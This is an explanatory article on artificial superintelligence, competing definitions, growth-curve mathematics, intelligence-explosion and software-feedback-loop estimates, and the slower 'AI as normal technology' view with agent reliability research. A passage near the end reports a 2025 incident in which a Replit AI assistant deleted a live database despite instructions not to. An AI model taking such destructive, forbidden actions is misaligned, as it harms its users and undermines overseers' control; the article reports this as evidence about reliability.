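# Artificial superintelligence and how fast it could change work and belief

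## What superintelligence means and what "exponential" change would be

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system. Human-level AI is a nearer goal. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach it within the next decade. Researchers disagree sharply about how quickly AI beyond that level would arrive and how quickly it would change people's work and beliefs. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people using "superintelligence" and "exponential" to mean different things.

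In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including original science, sound judgement and social skills. A program that only plays chess does not qualify because its ability is limited to one field. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not intellects. They can do things no individual can, but they are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a conversation. The definition leaves open what the system consists of and whether it is conscious.

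Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most mental tasks. An ASI, by their definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could pass any test by building an ASI and giving it the problem. A system that matched a good specialist in every field would be far beyond AGI but still short of ASI, so two people who give different dates for "superintelligence" may have different systems in mind.

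*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that humans are themselves narrow and that generality is the wrong goal. It proposes specialised systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks, including tasks no human can do. If AI develops that way, work could change enormously without any single system meeting the definition of ASI. Genewein and colleagues warn that even an ASI would face physical and computational limits, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

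### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. Good (1965) gave the better-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose a machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design even better ones. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

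Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human help. The argument is that AI would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case just keeping the same pace would require better designers. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

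*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, would be surprised if that intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The "Singularity" is the point beyond which existing ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Vinge listed symptoms of its approach, including automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. Ideas that once took decades to enter the culture seemed by 1993 to need about eighteen months, though Vinge admitted that this impression might come from an ageing writer's loss of imagination. Vinge also wrote that the prediction could fail if hardware progress levelled off because nobody managed to automate the increasingly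 complex work of designing hardware.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broader claim that the rate of technological progress itself keeps rising, because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Kurzweil estimated that this rate doubles every decade, and argued that people underestimate long-run change because they expect the recent pace to continue. By this estimate, the first 25 years of the twenty-first century would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and the whole century would bring about 20,000 years of progress.

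Those totals are a little high because they assume that progress runs at twice the 2001 rate throughout the first decade, four times that rate throughout the second, and so on. If the rate doubles smoothly each decade, the totals are about 67 years and 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress". Kurzweil's firmest data are much narrower, covering the computing speed that $1,000 could buy across 49 twentieth-century machines.

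### Linear, exponential, faster than exponential, S-shaped

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same proportion in each equal period. In everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% annual interest, for example, take 35 years to double.

A measure from AI research, the time horizon, helps illustrate the differences. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The table starts with a time horizon of one hour.

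| How the time horizon grows | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: one more hour every 7 months | 2.7 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Exponential: doubles every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 35 hours |
| Exponential: doubles every 4 months | 8 hours | 512 hours |
| S-shaped: doubles every 4 months at first, ceiling of 100 hours | 7.5 hours | 84 hours |
| Faster than exponential: first doubling takes 4 months, each later one half as long as the last | No finite value after month 8 | No finite value |

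A difference of only three months in the doubling time therefore determines whether a system can do about a week of full-time work (35 hours) or about three months of it (512 hours). Both doubling times are close to measured ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a group that tests AI systems, reports a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023.

Exponential growth is also easy to overlook at the start. Kurzweil describes the internet growing from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers over two years in the 1980s, and the public barely noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everyone noticed.

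One equation produces the last three shapes in the table. Let N be the quantity and a its growth rate per unit, so N increases at a speed of a × N. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. If a shrinks as N rises, because food, data or money runs short, the curve forms an S and levels off at a ceiling. If a rises with N, growth is faster than exponential.

The early part of an S-curve looks exponential because the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At one hour out of a possible hundred, the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be with no ceiling. After a year the S-curve in the table stands at 7.5 hours and the pure exponential at 8, a gap too small to spot in noisy data. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the two curves would still be within 5% of each other after three years. So nobody can tell from a run of exponential growth alone how far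 away the ceiling is.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens. Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and its cost kept falling throughout. The pattern has held through four transitions, but that doesn't guarantee a fifth. Bostrom, who also expected superintelligence fairly soon, thought the steady doubling of processor speed was of little use for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead. Beyond that, forecasters would have to consider directly what was physically possible.

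In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next two, the next one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 months. The curve is a hyperbola, and mathematicians call the point where the value becomes infinite a singularity. Genewein and colleagues think recursive self-improvement could in principle produce this pattern, if better AI speeds up AI research and the faster research gives still better AI.

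World population is a well-documented case outside AI. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They supposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping itself alive and grows faster. The curve matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7% and reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The researchers chose Friday 13 November as the exact day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says they chose it as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

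The date has now passed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but from about 1993 population fell behind it as birth rates dropped. The curve had closely fit two thousand years of data, but it stopped fitting once the mechanism behind it changed. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that limits in any finite system usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity, producing an S-curve. However, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the old acceleration relied on more people producing more ideas and stopped when population growth slowed, and that AI could restart it by turning money directly into researchers.

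### Ability, adoption and social change

A growth curve describes one quantity, but people discussing AI often switch between three that change at different speeds. AI ability is what systems can do when tested. Adoption, which economists call diffusion, is the spread of AI through firms and institutions, along with the changes they make to use it. Social change is what happens to jobs, laws, schools, families and beliefs.

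If computing power grows exponentially, ability may grow exponentially or only linearly, depending on how the two are related. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year, with wide uncertainty. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. But if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, ability rises by that amount each year, which is linear growth.

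Adoption of AI can speed up even if its abilities don't improve. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small business could then afford work that only a few laboratories can pay for now, even if nobody had built a better model. Abilities can also improve without an immediate change in adoption. An AI system can prove a famous theorem without changing how any office works the next day.

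To describe the effects on work, we also need to distinguish tasks, jobs and roles. A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as checking a prescription for dangerous combinations of drugs. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A role is that person's position among other people, including what they are responsible for, who relies on them and what standing they have. If software takes over the prescription checks, a hospital pharmacist loses a task. The job may shrink, stay the same size or take on other tasks. The role may change even if the job survives, because the pharmacist is now responsible for checks that someone else's software made. The number of tasks AI can do is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs will disappear, and even weaker evidence of how roles will change.

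A belief system is a set of views that a group shares about what is true, whom to trust and what is worth doing. It includes beliefs about facts, trust in experts and institutions (and now in machines), the idea that work gives life its worth, and religion. There is no reason to expect all of these to change at the same speed, since a person can drop a mistaken belief about a tax in an afternoon and keep the same religion for life.

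### AI in December 2026

As of December 2026, AI does specialist work in many fields and in some has surpassed what any specialist had achieved. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include an AI proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI has also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The most impressive runs are still expensive, and ability is uneven, or "jagged". *The economic alignment problem of artificial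 intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison across ten kinds of mental ability in which models such as ChatGPT did very well at mathematics, reading and writing, and badly at storing long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

Some researchers expect AI to fit a century of change into about a decade. Others expect the change to take decades, because firms and institutions adapt slowly however good the technology is. A third group falls between these views and expects the slowest steps in each process to limit how fast change happens. Other researchers worry less about speed than about people gradually losing influence over their own institutions.

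## The case that a century of change could fit into a decade

The most detailed argument for very fast change comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do almost all the mental work of research, a century of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years. They use "technological progress" to include scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as well as inventions and engineering. The decade would begin soon after what they call parity, when AI contributes about as much to research as all human researchers together. In March 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

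They argue that research effort drives technology, that AI will multiply research effort enormously, and that the increase will be large enough to overcome steeply diminishing returns.

### How fast research effort could grow

Research effort is the total thinking that people and AI put into research. The human part grows by about 4% a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the AI part by how many AI researchers of a given ability the world's computers could run. They think this number could grow about 25-fold each year.

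The figure is the product of two trends. The first is that AI is becoming more efficient to run. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text). By early 2025, a model with better test scores cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or about tenfold a year. The second is that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains to run more copies, and kept the same share of them on research, the number of AIs doing research would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold each year.

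MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers alongside about ten million human ones. At the growth rates they assume, total research effort would rise by only 28% in the first year, because people would still be doing most of the work. It would grow almost sixfold in the second year and more than twentyfold in the third. The AI researchers would outnumber the human ones after about 17 months, and would outnumber all living people after three and a half years.

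MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, which they get by dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. The ratio falls to roughly 80 if growth is measured by how often each doubles, since AI research effort would double about every eleven weeks.

The estimate that AI research effort would grow 25 times a year could be too low. It leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, which might raise it to 75. It also assumes that companies would only run more AI researchers, when they could run cleverer ones instead. But the estimate could be too high, because prices fall partly due to cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates that try to isolate better algorithms, and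 gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. These estimates measure something a little different from prices, but if 2.5 is right, AI research effort would grow about 6 times a year.

Even that slower rate would multiply AI research effort by about 90 million in a decade, so the exact rate matters less than whether growth continues. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electrical power and other resources, probably within ten years.

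### How much research a century of progress needs

Doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as many researchers would do a year's research only about thirty times faster.

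They put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents are λ = 0.75, which reflects duplicated research, and β = 2.4, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, the rise in S^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). With research effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

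This gives "a century of progress" a definite meaning, which Kurzweil's version lacked. It is a hundred years of growth at 1.25%, or about a 3.5-fold rise in productivity. To fit it into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the research effort this would take as follows:

1. S^0.75 must become ten times as large, so research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
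2. Ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast. Research effort must therefore grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years.
3. Together these make 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

This figure is slightly too low, because a century of 4% growth multiplies research effort by 50, not 29. Using 50 gives about 1,090. MacAskill and Moorhouse also solve the problem numerically without the sudden jump at the start, and find that research effort must roughly double every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade.

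They then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the ten years after parity. In the conservative one, power limits have already stopped training runs from growing, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. In the aggressive one, parity comes early and AI speeds up its own improvement.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
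|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

The conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of about 10,000 and, under the equation, yields roughly three centuries of progress in a decade. So the argument can hold even if its growth rates are far off.

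The argument is more vulnerable to an error in the equation itself. The exponents come from the period between 1930 and 2015, when research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Nobody has seen what happens when it grows ten-million-fold in a decade, and duplicated research could become a much worse problem at that scale. The equation also assumes that new ideas raise productivity immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there could be a lag of a few years, but think it would only delay the fast decade.

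### The software feedback loop

AI progress has so far relied on a growing supply of chips. In a software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, without more chips. The conservative scenario doesn't include this loop, so the case for a compressed century doesn't depend on it. But the loop matters a great deal for how abrupt the change would be.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, longer than the two months the first doubling took. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a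 half months, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting faster, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

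The general version needs one number, r, which is how many times software performance doubles each time cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles. Each doubling of performance therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days.

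| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 32 times better after ten months, then ever slower |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,000 times better after a year |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | No finite value after day 102 |

The initial doubling time of 30 days is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that millions of automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. They also point out that even r = 0.7 would bring a dramatic year. They think the thirtyfold gain in that case roughly matches what the best AI systems were achieving each year from software, hardware and spending combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all the work of AI research.

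In reality no quantity becomes infinite, because r must fall to zero as software approaches whatever limit physics sets. That limit may be far away, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings. If r stayed at 2, all 17 would fit into the 102 days in the table.

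#### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The research group Epoch AI's central estimates, which Eth and Davidson collect, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error. The image recognition estimate, which matters most for modern AI, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

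Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a range of 1 to 4, because the figures measure only efficiency and miss new abilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, and in this loop the number of chips is fixed. More efficient software would let each experiment use less computing power, and AI researchers might design experiments better or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how far that would make up for the fixed number of chips.

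Training time could also slow progress. A leading model can take months to train, so doublings every few days would be impossible if each one needed a new model. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay the acceleration but not prevent it, since companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds that the loop would accelerate at roughly even. A more recent estimate by Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, is close to that but uses a different method. It separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Efficiency determines how much research the chips can do on the tasks AI already handles, and capability determines what share of AI research tasks it can handle. Both have to improve fast enough for the loop to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress,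 and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing efficiency's yearly growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 rate for research staff (both in logarithms). The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons and the variation in the length of research tasks, which together suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

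In a simulation that drew every input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The result depends heavily on one poorly measured input, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, but 85% of the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would stop the loop. That possibility is the main reason Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate.

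An r of 1.07 would make each doubling take about 96% as long as the last, barely an acceleration. At the bottom of the range each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, and at the top it would take about a third less time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1, and that they rest on poor measures of research and its results. Historical data therefore can't show whether the loop would accelerate. Measurements inside AI companies offer a more direct test.

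### Experiments and machines

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. Researchers running a drug trial, however clever, have to wait to see what happens to the patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs would make progress slower than in their basic model, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

They allow for it by splitting research effort into thinking and physical work. About 70% of research spending goes on labour, so they give thinking an exponent of 0.7 and physical inputs an exponent of 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow, the requirement for thinking rises from 620 to 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000. The conservative scenario still exceeds this a thousandfold.

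This calculation assumes that enough extra thinking can always replace missing equipment. That is plausible for some research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could find new results in old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the rest. A single AI system could also be expert in many fields and notice connections that specialists miss. People who lost desk research jobs to AI could run more experiments, and robots could take over that work later.

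They also argue that the slowest fields don't set the overall pace. Medicine and particle physics could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly, and the average could still amount to a century of progress. This argument works better if progress is measured by counting discoveries than by productivity, which is what their equation uses. As they concede in a note, a field that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so its gains add less and less to the total. A thousand new theorems might count as major intellectual progress but hardly affect what a hospital or a building firm can do.

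MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more serious concession in another note. AI researchers might first take on the work that is easiest to divide among them, and the remaining work might increasingly consist of experiments that must happen one after another. Progress might then depend on the logarithm of research effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of speed. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast as today, even if ideas never get harder to find. They write that under these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

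The result is weaker still if research effort grows steadily, because effort then reaches the ten-million-fold level only at the end of the decade. Progress would average about seven times today's speed, giving 70 years' worth in the decade instead of 300, and less if ideas also get harder to find. That would still be an extraordinary decade, but the conclusion depends on how far thinking can replace waiting, which the growth in research effort doesn't determine.

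MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the physical limits to loosen eventually. In the past, factories needed more workers as well as more machines, so a shortage of workers limited how fast industry could grow. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could mine materials, build factories and make more robots. Industry could then keep doubling without more human labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to build the first generations of robots.

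### The last century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a decade might be like by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the moon by mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, thirty new states form and write constitutions within a year.

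A century of technological change in a decade would be hard to handle because people don't speed up along with their technology. If everything sped up equally, people would think, argue and vote ten times as fast, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another way to picture the problem, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

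The Cuban missile crisis is their clearest example. With a century compressed into a decade, it lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. In the real crisis, the decision-makers had time to change their minds. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

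Institutions have fixed timetables too. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. In 2020 a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, even though officials were trying to hurry. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much in those 15 days as it does in 150 days now. Elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would fall behind in the same way, and so would the process of trying a policy, seeing it fail and replacing it.

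The replay isn't evidence that such a decade will happen. It also speeds up some events that depend on people, such as wars and the founding of states, which might not really keep pace with technology. But human decisions could fall behind technology even without a full tenfold acceleration. If technology advanced three times as fast, a decision that now has to be made within a year would have to be made within four months. AI advisers could help people understand the choices more quickly, though people would still need time to trust the advice and agree with one another.

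### Putting dates on it

The growth argument describes what would follow parity but gives little basis for predicting when parity will come. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on a similar feedback loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In their scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading American company in early 2027, then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

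When the scenario was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. They have revised their dates several times since. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and he now estimated around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A delay of a few years is a large error for anyone who planned around 2027, but it makes little difference to the argument about what happens after parity.

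Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that AI able to build its own successor could exist within two years, possibly sooner (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). His list of dated predictions puts it slightly later, in December 2028. He also predicts that a team of people and AI will make a Nobel-winning discovery by April 2027, that companies run entirely by AI will earn tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that two-legged robots will be doing useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028.

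If AI starts to improve itself, Clark expects everything that used to take ten years to take one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same tenfold acceleration, but Clark reaches it without a model, by extending recent trends and watching changes at work. He can now produce in minutes a set of research charts that used to take weeks, and Claude, Anthropic's own AI, writes most of the company's code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be this powerful, although Clark also says that slowing its development would probably be good if the whole world could coordinate to do it. His experience also comes from a software company full of people eager to use AI, where new tools spread about as easily as they could anywhere.

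## The case that change will take decades

Most people work in places, such as hospitals, schools and government offices, that change far more slowly than an AI company. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they released in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but they expect this to take decades, with people staying in control throughout.

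In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many slow steps lie between the two. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to accept or reject their view. They also call the view a prescription as much as a prediction, because they think people should keep control of AI and expect that they will. This makes the view hard to test. If firms handed their most important decisions to AI within five years, the prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the firms had ignored their advice.

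Some who expect change to take decades divide the path from invention to social change into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In programming, the method is the language model and the product is the coding agent, which writes and tests code by itself. During early adoption, programmers learn to use the agent well. During adaptation, organisations, laws and customs change to make full use of it, which might mean that companies write their own software instead of buying it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun, even in software.

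### Methods and real-world practice

AI systems can improve very fast when a computer can supply both the practice and the scoring. The chess program AlphaZero played against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produced better data for the software. But each round happened on real roads, where mistakes can kill, and the process took more than two decades. In 2025 the company Waymo still offered no rides on freeways or in snow, according to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay.

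Narayanan and Kapoor expect much other work to resemble driving more than chess. Firms keep some of their most valuable knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, so AI would have to learn it on the job. New medicines and economic policies need experiments on people, and no society is likely to let AI developers run those as fast as they would like.

In the debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan what would happen if AI could learn mostly from games, code and simulations, and then apply those skills where data is hard to collect. Narayanan replied that this would count strongly against this speed limit, according to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*. So a laboratory result could refute this part of the framework, though not the whole.

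Driving is also an unusually hard case. An office worker can throw away a bad draft, so companies can release AI for office work long before it is dependable and learn from millions of users at once.

### Products and reliability

In 2023, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam that American lawyers have to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether AI can practise law. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models recall well, and it tests few of the skills lawyers use with clients and courts. They think that in other professions too, the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble the work. Coding tests, for example, measure coding and debugging, which Narayanan estimates make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company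 releases.

One of their examples is out of date. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest. But *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, points out that by May 2026 people at some companies wrote very little code by hand.

Test scores also don't show whether an AI agent's failures are predictable. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on the same seven tasks out of ten, and then a firm can give it those seven and leave the others to people. But another agent with the same score might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and then somebody has to check all of its work.

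In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but they removed 24 that contained errors.

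| Part of reliability | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent get the same result each time? | Ran every task five times | Low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness: does it cope with small changes? | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but some did much worse after rewording |
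| Predictability: does it know when it has failed? | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence came closer to the real success rate, but on general tasks it separated successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety: how much harm do its mistakes do? | Had an AI judge look for broken rules in the customer service tasks | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem |

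To measure consistency, the team scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Over many runs, an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16.

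The team averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They kept safety separate because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, accuracy rose steeply, but according to Narayanan's keynote, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most of that improvement came in customer service.

The scoring explains part of this gap. An agent that fails a task all five times gets the top consistency score of 1. If a better version succeeds about half the time, its consistency on that task falls almost to zero, even though it is more useful. Most models already handled tool failures and new data formats well, so those scores had little room to rise. The results also come from only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and companies have released stronger models since.

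Even so, unpredictable failures are a serious obstacle to leaving an agent unsupervised. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks can be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable on its own. Poor reliability therefore slows the replacement of workers much more than it slows workers' use of AI.

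### Early adoption

People take time to learn a new tool, and many who have access to it hardly use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. From that survey, researchers estimated that generative AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain for each hour of use. The survey took place before coding agents became common.

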